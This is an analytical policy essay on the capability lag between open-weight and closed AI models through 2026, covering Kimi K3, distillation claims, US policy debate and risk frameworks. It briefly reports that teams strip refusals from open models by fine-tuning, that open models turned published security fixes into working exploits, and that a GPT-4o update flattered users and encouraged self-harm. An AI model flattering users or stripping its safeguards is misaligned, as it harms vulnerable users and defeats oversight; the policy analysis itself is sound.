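Mozilla estimated that closed models' time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months and were 1.74 times as long as those of open-weight models, which puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind. At that ratio, an open-weight counterpart to Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours, would manage about 7 hours. Mozilla also estimated that open-weight horizons were doubling every 3.9 months, fast enough to close the gap in about eleven months, but METR's tests supply too little data to support that forecast. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models* pointed out that METR had last tested a Chinese model in November 2025, when Kimi K2 did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was by then more than eight months old.

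All these methods measure how old a closed model is when an open-weight model matches it. NTIA's plan depends on how long officials and defenders will have before an open-weight model matches today's best closed model, which nobody can measure in advance. Past lags are a fair forecast of that time only if closed developers keep advancing at a similar pace and open developers keep following in the same way.

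The lag in hacking ability seemed to shrink in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, while estimates of the general lag stayed flat or grew. This is probably because open-weight models had further to catch up in hacking, where R1 had been much weaker than in mathematics. Developers then concentrated on coding and agents, which would have improved hacking too. If so, the hacking lag shrank until it was about as long as the general one, and there is no reason to expect it to keep shrinking.

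The gap between open and closed models may not have shrunk much. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on an index of hacking tests. That estimate falls within AISI's ranges for both 2025 (6 to 10 months) and 2026 (4 to 7 months).

The lag hardly matters for attacks that start from a published fix. Epoch AI reported the same month that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 per attack.

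### What Kimi K3 could do

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, up from 1 trillion in Kimi K2, and was the largest open-weight model at its release. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the model divides its work among 896 groups of parameters, called experts, and uses 16 at a time. The company said that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat every other model Moonshot tested.

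Early independent results agreed. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of economically useful work. K3 scored 57, behind Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. The next open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51. K3 came first on a test of automating tasks across business software.

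On a ranking of professional work in fields such as law and finance, K3 had 1,668 points and Fable 5 had 1,760. The ranking uses the Elo system, borrowed from chess, in which a lead of d points gives the weaker side an expected share of wins of

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

With d at 92, judges would prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 37% of the time. That gap might reasonably not matter to someone choosing a model for routine office work.

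The Axios headline relied on rankings from Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers to the same request. K3 ranked first for building the visible parts of websites and ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in the broader text ranking. These preferences are informative about web design, which people can judge by looking, but much less so about whether a model can find a subtle flaw in a proof or run a long project unsupervised.

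K3 did worse on harder independent tests. In UK AISI and CAISI's hacking assessment, it did better than GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the best closed models. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported a similar weakness in mathematics. After a week of use, Semafor's Reed Albergotti called the early technical verdict "kind of 'meh'" and said K3 used far more tokens than its American counterparts. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 cost $0.95 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.47 for GLM-5.2.

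The way Artificial Analysis tests closed models also makes K3 look better by comparison. Mozilla noted that the index scores Fable 5 and Sol as customers receive them, with fallbacks. When a request triggers Fable 5's safeguards, for example, a weaker model may answer instead. This comparison is right for a buyer, but it understates what the closed models themselves can do.

AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3*, a newsletter post written soon after the launch, that K3 was at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six. He noted that a preliminary, unofficial ECI score placed K3 exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. He thought many of the gains came from K3's size, which was about the largest that Claude Opus might be, and he doubted that Moonshot could make another jump of that kind soon.

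### Six releases compared

The simple rule gives a much shorter lag for K3 than Mowshowitz's guess. Only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored at least 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Fable 5 came out in June, so K3 was about a month behind. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the developer yaroslavvb applied the same rule and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. CAISI had rated GLM-5.2 level with the older GPT-5.2 in overall ability.

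The table gives each model's lag on the day of its release. Some models appear twice because the methods give different lags. Rows marked "calculated" come from applying the simple rule to published scores, without accounting for uncertainty.

| Open-weight model | Released | Closed model matched | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 16 | Epoch AI's 2024 study, in TIME |
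| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | o1-preview (September 2024) | 4.3 | *How far behind are open models* |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | o3 (April 2025) | 3.3 | Calculated from Epoch AI |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | o1 (December 2024) | 7.6 | Calculated from Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
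| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | about 1 | Calculated from *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | None named | 4 or more, probably 6 | Mowshowitz |

The long lag for gpt-oss-120b partly reflects OpenAI's decision to build it to run on one chip, and its ECI score is unusually uncertain. An open-weight model's lag is also shortest on release day and grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so Epoch AI's daily averages are more informative than the lag at any single launch.

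Every estimate in the table for 2025 and 2026 models is below the one-year gap that Epoch AI estimated in 2024. The estimates are too scattered to show a trend since R1.

The risk from open-weight models can grow even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis argued that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. An attacker, like a buyer, only needs a model that is good enough for the task. If open-weight models stay six months behind, they will still reach each dangerous level of ability that closed models reach, six months later.

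### Whether Moonshot distilled Claude

The White House claimed that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable 5. Some AI experts doubted this, according to a TechCrunch report that Semafor cited. Mowshowitz thought that distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable 5, had clearly contributed to K3 but was nowhere near the full explanation.

The dates support him. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot launched K3 in mid-July. Training a model with trillions of parameters takes months, so Fable 5's outputs could have shaped only the last stages of K3's training, though older Claude models could have contributed earlier. Moonshot's new architecture and K3's size don't depend on copying anyone's outputs.

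The Decoder suggested that K3's weak results in hacking and mathematics might be signs of distillation. That is plausible for hacking, because Fable 5 refuses many security requests and so would have given Moonshot few examples to learn from. It is less convincing for mathematics, because closed models don't refuse mathematical questions. A developer that had concentrated on popular benchmarks, or had less computing power for the later stages of training, could produce the same pattern without distillation.

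A developer that depends on distillation needs a stronger closed model to learn from, so it could follow closely but would struggle to overtake. Closed developers could lengthen such a developer's lag by detecting accounts that collect outputs in bulk, although the trade in stolen and resold accounts makes that difficult. If distillation contributed little, stricter account checks would slow open developers very little. The Decoder noted that American supporters of open-weight models increasingly regard distillation as a legitimate technique. This makes a common industry policy against it less likely.

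### A model too big for most people to run

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues both defended and criticised open-weight models on the basis of five properties, including wider access, customisation and private use. Their main example was Llama 2, whose smaller versions an enthusiast could run at home. K3 needs far more hardware. The table shows roughly what it takes to hold its weights, assuming Nvidia H100 chips with 80 GB of memory each, rented at $2 per chip per hour.

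| Precision of each parameter | Memory for the weights | Chips needed | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 70 | $140 |
| 8 bits | 2.8 TB | 35 | $70 |
| 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 18 | $36 |

These are minimum figures, because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing. The model uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so only about 50 billion parameters are active for each token. That greatly reduces the arithmetic, but the other 98% of the parameters still have to be stored. Owners can keep some of them in cheaper, slower memory, but the model then answers more slowly.

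Hardly any individual can run K3 at home, but a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group can run it. The cheapest set-up in the table would cost about $860 a day to rent. The actors with the most money, some of whom are also the most dangerous, can therefore still use the model without the developer's knowledge.

Most other people will use K3 through a hosting company, which can keep logs and close accounts, as Moonshot can for its own customers. This looks more like access to a closed model, except that many competing hosts offer K3 and a user can choose the one that checks its users least. Kapoor and colleagues had suggested that developers could arrange some monitoring with specialised hosts. That idea is more useful for very large models than it was for Llama 2, because people can run them in fewer places.

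Fine-tuning K3 takes more memory than running it, so customisation also becomes a job for specialists. But one capable team can remove K3's refusals and share the result, as others have done with Qwen. Moonshot published some of the software it uses to run the model efficiently, which makes the work easier.

Nobody can recall downloaded copies, whatever their size. But fewer people will keep a file of several terabytes than a small image model, so removing K3 from the main download sites would have more effect than removing Stable Diffusion would have had.

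Moonshot had not announced a licence when it launched K3. Its earlier releases did not indicate what the terms would be, since Epoch AI lists Kimi K2 as restricted but K2.5 and K2.6 as unrestricted. As with Alibaba's licences, the terms matter more to businesses than to attackers.

The protection that size provides will probably not last. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. If that pattern holds, enthusiasts will be able to run a model as good as K3 at home by about the summer of 2027. Kapoor and colleagues' description would then fully apply to models of K3's ability, after a year's delay.

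### The American response

Investors reacted first. Google's shares fell by 4.4% on the day of the launch, SpaceX's by 3.1% and Nvidia's by more than 2%, although nobody can be sure how much of that was due to K3. Mowshowitz compared the reaction with the panic over R1 eighteen months before. He described a pattern in which a Chinese company releases a model, somebody cites an impressive benchmark, and commentators conclude that America's lead has gone. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy, answered the Axios headline with "No it didn't", but called K3 impressive.

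The Trump administration sent mixed messages about K3. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the hacking assessment of K3 as proof that the United States still led. The White House, in alleging distillation, treated K3 as a serious rival built with American work. David Sacks had used the launch to argue that American companies should stop refusing tasks that Chinese models perform.

Mowshowitz objected to that conclusion, arguing that if American companies switch off their safeguards because K3 exists, they release something more dangerous than K3. His objection is stronger the longer the lag. If the lag were one month, American safeguards would withhold very little that an attacker couldn't soon download, but with a lag of six months, and more in hacking, they still withhold a good deal.

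According to Mozilla, Washington also debated a ban on Chinese open-weight models between July and September and declined to impose one. Albergotti had argued in Semafor that a ban would be futile to enforce and that the country should prepare for a world in which anyone can download powerful models without guardrails. On marginal risk, the case against a ban is strong, because it would bind American firms and hospitals that obey the law while a foreign attacker would still download K3. A ban might reduce other risks, such as hidden behaviour in models that American companies depend on, but Kapoor and colleagues were not weighing those harms.

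The technology industry was divided. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that open-weight systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called that overstated and said that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argued that a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Delangue's claim is more plausible for organisations with security teams like Hugging Face's than for hospitals.

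### Releases after K3

The gap kept widening and narrowing for the rest of the year. Mozilla reported that on 1 September the best open-weight model was five ECI points behind the best closed one, or about four months of progress at 14 points a year. Moonshot later published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the French company Mistral published those of Mistral Large 4. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that K3.1 Pro had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, a narrow result that is weak evidence for the title's claim.

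Artificial Analysis also rebuilt its index so that developers can't train on most of the test. If open-weight models fall further than closed ones on the new version, this would support the suspicion that training towards public benchmarks had made the gap look smaller than it was.

Closed developers then moved ahead again. Between 9 and 18 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google completed its Gemini 4 series, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A summary on AIAIAI.FYI of Hugging Face's autumn report put open models two to five months behind closed ones, at a tenth of the cost. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and its range is at the low end of the independent estimates.

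Most of the leading open-weight models still came from China, but American companies were trying to change that. Amazon announced its first open-weight model and Nvidia planned to expand its Nemotron family, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, which relayed a CNBC report in December. In the latest week CNBC cited, Chinese developers' models produced 73% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That figure includes closed Chinese models and covers one platform popular with programmers. American products still had 81% of AI app downloads in the third quarter.

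Anthropic also adjusted its safeguards. It said Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1, and it offered Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions on hacking and biology, to organisations that pass its checks. Outsiders have yet to confirm the 55% figure. If it is right, some defenders who turned to Chinese models in July because closed models refused to help would have had less reason to do so by November.

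## How the framework's authors and its critics changed their views

In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, welcomed signs that the two sides of the debate over open models were moving closer together. Large developers had begun to publish some models and keep others closed, and experts were writing about options between fully open and fully closed release. By July 2026, when Kimi K3 prompted talk in Washington of banning Chinese models, people from both sides had signed papers together, and a few had revised their forecasts.

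### Kapoor and Narayanan on resilience

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was one of Kapoor's co-authors on the February 2024 paper. In April 2025 the two published an essay, "AI as Normal Technology", which argued that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and that its economic effects will spread slowly. They proposed to deal with misuse through resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. According to a critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they advised governments to make reducing uncertainty a priority and to avoid drastic measures that would do damage if AI turned out to be ordinary.

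Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to the subject in May 2026 in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson accepted their view of the labour market but thought that AI's unforeseen dangers could justify extraordinary government action, including stopping companies from selling some products. They answered that a measure is more extraordinary if it restricts activity because of predicted harm, burdens people who aren't causing the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, and that a government needs a stronger justification when more of these apply.

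They then argued that restrictions on AI models would not hold. Nuclear nonproliferation has been at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimated that open-weight models and paid access to closed ones kept publicly available capabilities at most a few months behind the frontier. To lengthen that delay, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even ordinary customers' access to closed ones. They recalled that the American government tried in the 1990s to restrict encryption software, which now protects online banking, and later gave up.

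In their 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues said that nobody had shown much added risk for most kinds of misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan made a different argument in 2026, accepting that AI poses misuse risks but arguing that restriction would have serious drawbacks and gain little time. Their estimate of the lag held up well: two months later, UK AISI put it at 4 to 7 months for hacking. But a short lag also weakens the 2024 assumption that defenders will have better tools than attackers, which Kapoor and Narayanan did not address.

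In 2024 the paper assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. In 2026 they conceded that AI "might once again upset the offense-defense balance", and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would be at real risk. They also accepted that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and thought that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

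Kapoor and Narayanan were optimistic mainly because of the history of fuzzers. These tools are free to download and have for years found software flaws faster than any human, and defenders made them a standard tool. The comparison is good for finding flaws, which is what the 2024 verdict covered. It is weaker for exploiting them, because a fuzzer can make a program crash but doesn't write the attack, and GLM-5.3 later could. The essay came out before GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so Kapoor and Narayanan did not have those results.

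They acknowledged the weak point in their remedy. Resilience requires legislation, funding, and cooperation between many agencies and private bodies, which they said the US government is not known for doing well. They thought the government should get better at it anyway, because a country that relies on nonproliferation will be badly exposed if somebody finds a cheaper way to train models. Overall, they kept their 2024 position on restrictions and narrowed their claim about cyberattack. They relied on history and the short lag, and did not repeat the six-step analysis.

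### Song, Bommasani and other authors of the 2024 paper

Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley, changed her views more. She co-wrote the February 2024 paper, which predicted that defenders would gain more than attackers from fast automated analysis. In April 2025 she, Wenbo Guo, Yujin Potter and others published *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, which argued that AI would probably benefit attackers more than defenders in the short term. An attacker can fail many times and keep trying, whereas a defender has to write a fix that works, test it and get people to install it.

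Song and her co-authors still used marginal risk to organise their analysis, so she changed a forecast but not the framework. They wrote about frontier AI in general, and their conclusion applies to closed models too. GLM-5.3 later built attacks from Firefox's published fixes, which supports their point about patching.

Bommasani was a lead writer of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a working group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom published in June 2025. Song was a co-author, as was Percy Liang of Stanford, another of the 2024 authors. The group said that evidence of AI helping novices towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had grown in the three months since its draft. It also argued that policymakers should consider harms that have not yet happened, since the damage from a nuclear weapon can be predicted without seeing one explode.

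That is a looser standard of proof than Bommasani and his colleagues applied in 2024, when the lack of known attacks counted heavily towards the low rating for automated flaw-finding. The group still favoured light measures: transparency, testing by outsiders and a system for reporting incidents.

In March 2026 a journal published the joint paper on technical safeguards by Casper and colleagues. Four of its authors, Bommasani, Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and Peter Henderson, had co-written the February 2024 paper. Their co-authors included Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper on open-sourcing highly capable models, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Together they wrote that open-weight models "could soon cross critical capability thresholds". They based this on reports from developers of closed models that their models were approaching such thresholds, and on an estimate that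 open-weight models lag closed ones by 6 to 12 months.

The four had not said this in 2024. But the argument is an inference from the lag, and Casper and colleagues did not measure what a release would add to existing tools. They also limited the paper to technical safeguards, not governance, which probably made it easier for people who disagreed about regulation to sign.

Henderson also co-wrote a December 2024 paper on evaluating how durable such safeguards are. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite it for the warning that flawed tests can make a safeguard look more robust than it is. This work develops a step that the 2024 framework covered only briefly. To judge how easily society can defend against an open-weight model, an analyst needs to know whether the model's own protections will survive its release.

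Bommasani, Yacine Jernite and Aviya Skowron, who all co-wrote the 2024 paper, wrote another joint paper with Hendrycks and others, *Beyond Release* (February 2025). They argued that publishing a model's components only partly determines who can use it, because people also need the hardware and the skill. Kimi K3, which few individuals can run, is an example.

Stanford HAI, which had published the 2023 brief, took up a different complaint in *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (August 2026). The article reports the views of the institute's director, James Landay, who was not one of the 2024 authors. Landay wants developers to publish training data and code as well as weights, since outsiders otherwise can't find out why a model behaves as it does. The article doesn't discuss marginal risk.

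### What Seger, Casper and their co-authors conceded

Seger's group argued in 2023 that there would one day be highly capable models that should not be open-sourced. Her later work focused more on managing open release. In 2024, after moving to the British think tank Demos, she published a survey of methods for managing the risks of open-weight models. Casper and colleagues partly based their own list on this survey. In the paper she signed with them, they credit openness with spreading research and decentralising power.

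Markus Anderljung, another of the 2023 authors, had moved towards resilience by May 2024. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which he co-wrote, argued that controlling the development and spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers appear, so society also has to adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan later made a similar argument, but Anderljung's group saw adaptation as a complement to controls on AI models.

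Neither dropped the concern about capability. The joint paper ends up close to Seger's 2023 position. It predicts that open-weight models will reach dangerous thresholds and recommends staged release, in which a developer gives access to a few users first and can still change its plans.

Casper pressed the point about irreversible release hardest. His October 2025 *Nature* article with Yarin Gal, "Customizable AI systems that anyone can adapt bring big opportunities and even bigger risks", compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

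Casper also worked on making open release safer. *Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 study he co-wrote with Kyle O'Brien, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI (who also co-wrote the 2024 paper) and others, tested filtering dangerous biology out of training data. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, and the filtered model resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models that developers had tried to make safe after training. However, the filter also removed many harmless documents. This work suggests that Casper doesn't want to stop open-weight models altogether. His main complaint is that developers don't take such precautions, and the RAND review he co-wrote supports it.

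### Anthropic after Kimi K3

In July 2026 a group of technology companies published an open letter defending open-weight models. The letter, hosted by Microsoft (2026), argues that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety, because many teams can examine an open model and fix its flaws, while a few closed models create "single points of failure". According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed it, although both sell closed models. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign.

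Amodei explained why in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said the company had never advocated a ban. He also argued on marginal-risk grounds that a ban would restrict legitimate American businesses but not the people who carry out attacks.

Amodei proposed stricter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He wrote that whether open models pose an increased risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Kapoor and colleagues had also wanted to settle the question with evidence, but they wanted evidence of added risk before governments put heavy burdens on open developers, while Amodei wanted governments to require the tests first.

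Amodei said that he was not seeking to ban open weights "as a category", but mandatory testing has little point unless a model can fail. If a government stops a developer from publishing a model that fails, it has restricted open weights in that case. By Kapoor and Narayanan's standards, such a restriction would be fairly extraordinary because it would act on predicted harm and burden developers instead of attackers, though a legislature could pass it in the normal way. They had asked supporters of intervention to say exactly where they would draw the line. Amodei named the risks to test for but gave no threshold.

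The test would also be harder for an open-weight model to pass, because its developer can't rely on filters and account monitoring as Meta did with Muse Spark. Amodei mentioned a possible solution, research by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio on training a model in separable modules so that developers could leave out the dangerous ones. But Concordia AI and Z.AI say researchers have demonstrated such methods only at small scale.

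Amodei disputed the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders. Biology worried him most, because a capable model might help someone create a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years to develop and distribute. Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with him about how many practical obstacles an attacker would face. They stress that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can act on these obstacles now, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The 2025 laboratory trial fits their view for that year's models. But Amodei was writing about more capable models, and the later review of the trial's transcripts found that 2026 models gave better advice.

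Anthropic's statements have not been fully consistent. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that Guillaume Princen, who runs the company's international business, said open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". If that were so, testing would not be needed to establish it. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, published in September, support its position better than Princen's remark does, although they cover one model and Anthropic competes with that model's developer.

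### Marginal risk in the International AI Safety Reports

Marginal risk had entered official use before any of this. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that people should judge greater openness in AI by its marginal risk. Governments commissioned the report, and 96 experts contributed. The writing group included Bommasani, Kapoor and Longpre from the 2024 paper, and Casper and Seger, two of its critics. Liang, Narayanan and Song were senior advisers.

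Given that membership, the consensus partly reflects the framework's authors agreeing with their own earlier position. Casper and Seger's role in writing the report is still significant, because they had reasons to object. The experts agreed on how to make the comparison but not on the answer, and said they continued to disagree on "several questions, minor and major". Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the work, added that policymakers would often have to weigh the benefits and risks of new advances without much scientific evidence. Marginal risk gives no guidance in that situation unless somebody also decides who has to supply the evidence.

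The 2026 edition came out in February. According to Concordia AI and Z.AI's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the edition still discusses the additional risk from open release and states that the benefits may outweigh it. The edition also warns that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, an objection OpenAI's researchers had raised in August 2025. It describes methods for making models resist tampering as promising but hard to make robust, and it leaves open who is responsible when somebody modifies a published model to cause harm.

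Official use of marginal risk became more cautious, but governments did not drop the idea. Concordia AI and Z.AI complain that most evaluations lack systematic baselines, but their source is the 2025 edition, which was finished before R1 came out. OpenAI, CAISI and UK AISI have since published evaluations with such baselines, so the complaint is out of date for the best evaluators, though RAND's review suggests it is still fair for most open-weight developers.

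### The November 2026 framework and a moving baseline

Concordia AI and Z.AI published their proposal in November 2026. Part of it deals with assessments going out of date. It recommends that developers repeat the affected tests after any of a set of "delta evaluation triggers", all of which are changes to the model or its release.

The list doesn't include changes in the baseline, such as a rival's new model, although they have changed the answer several times since 2024. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss and made gpt-oss look less significant. In 2026, closed developers' refusals made GLM-5.2 look more significant, because a model that would answer became more valuable. The periodic review of accumulated gains that Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend comes closest to covering such changes.

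A trigger based on the baseline would be easy to add before release. It would be less useful after release, since the developer can't withdraw the weights whatever the new tests show. It could still help warn defenders, inform the next release, and identify models for hosting companies to watch.

Concordia AI and Z.AI base the threshold on four considerations: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after the most capable attackers have modified it, and how much harm society can absorb. They consider a release unacceptable when the first three together outweigh society's resilience. They include resilience, as Kapoor and Narayanan would want, but still set a lower threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones.

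The proposal has two weaknesses. First, Concordia AI and Z.AI call for a "holistic judgment" without numbers, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a developer had applied it correctly. METR had the same difficulty with OpenAI's High threshold. Second, the proposal bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the closed frontier. A model that exceeds the frontier needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that matches it needs standard tests, and one well below it needs only light measures. As the frontier advances, a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 will eventually be well below it, but may still be able to attack a hospital. The framework would have to rely on its fixed red lines, which come from an earlier document on AI risk in general, to catch such cases.

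The framework presents Z.AI's own release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice because security partners tried the model before Z.AI published the weights. But GLM-5.3 probably did not meet the framework's green-zone condition for publishing weights, which requires that the risk stay acceptable after others have modified the model for harm. Two weeks of partner testing can do little to limit what modified copies will be able to do for years.

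### Containment against irreversibility

The best argument against restricting open-weight models is that nobody can contain the capability. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, drew this conclusion in June from the Five Eyes warning about AI and cyber threats, which he read as a sign that the agencies no longer believed they could limit powerful hacking tools to trustworthy users.

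Uren's case was premature in June, since even Kimi K3, a month later, could not take over any of the ExploitBench targets. GLM-5.3 made the case much stronger at the end of August. But the defenders in Project Glasswing had spent the intervening months finding flaws, so a short delay had some value, as Kapoor and Narayanan had acknowledged.

The argument also depends on how many developers hold back. If one developer or one country does, others will publish similar models, as Kimi K2 shows for gpt-oss, but that doesn't prove that restraint by every leading developer would fail. Open models lag closed ones by only a short time partly because a handful of companies choose to publish their best models, so it is circular to cite the short lag as proof that those choices don't matter. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the techniques are well known and that adversaries, especially states, can catch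 up in months. That is convincing for states, but a ransomware gang can't train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so it has to download one or get into a closed one through a stolen account.

The best argument on the other side is that release is irreversible. Concordia AI and Z.AI note that a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Image generators provide the clearest evidence, because offenders are still using open models that nobody can withdraw, while X ended most of the Grok abuse within weeks. DeepSeek-R1 is weaker evidence. Its weights can't be withdrawn either, but R1 was poor at hacking and better models soon replaced it, so its permanence seems to have done little harm.

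The permanence of an open release can also protect users. According to Stanford HAI, a Commerce Department export-control order forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline temporarily. Critics of open release can point out that governments have no such control over GLM-5.2. But Landay concluded that anyone who relies on a closed model can lose it in a trade dispute.

A simple calculation shows how the two arguments interact. Suppose a developer can publish a model now or spend *m* months finding out whether publication does more harm than good. There is a chance *q* that it does, at a cost of *C* a month. Otherwise publication brings a benefit of *B* a month. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in *k* months anyway, holding back a harmful model prevents only *k* months of harm. For any *m* up to *k*, the delay is worthwhile if

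q × C × k > (1 − q) × B × m

The developer of a closed model has less need to wait, because it could launch at once and withdraw the model after *m* months if the tests went badly. The table assumes a 10% chance of net harm and shows the longest testing period that would be worth the delay.

| Time until a rival publishes an equal model | Monthly harm equals monthly benefit | Monthly harm is five times the benefit |
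|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 days | 17 days |
| 6 months | 20 days | 3.3 months |
| 24 months | 2.7 months | 13 months |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. In the summer of 2026 the strongest open-weight model for hacking changed about every four to six weeks, from GLM-5.2 to K3 to GLM-5.3. At that pace a single developer can justify only a short delay, and Z.ai's two-week delay looks reasonable. If the leading developers agreed to test before publishing, *k* would be the time until somebody outside the group caught up, and much longer tests would be worthwhile.

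Irreversibility is therefore a better argument for a common rule than for restraint by one company. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a rule under which a model's openness would depend on "demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure". This reverses the burden of proof in the 2024 paper. The rule would have to include the Chinese companies that publish most of the leading open-weight models. Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thought China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too.
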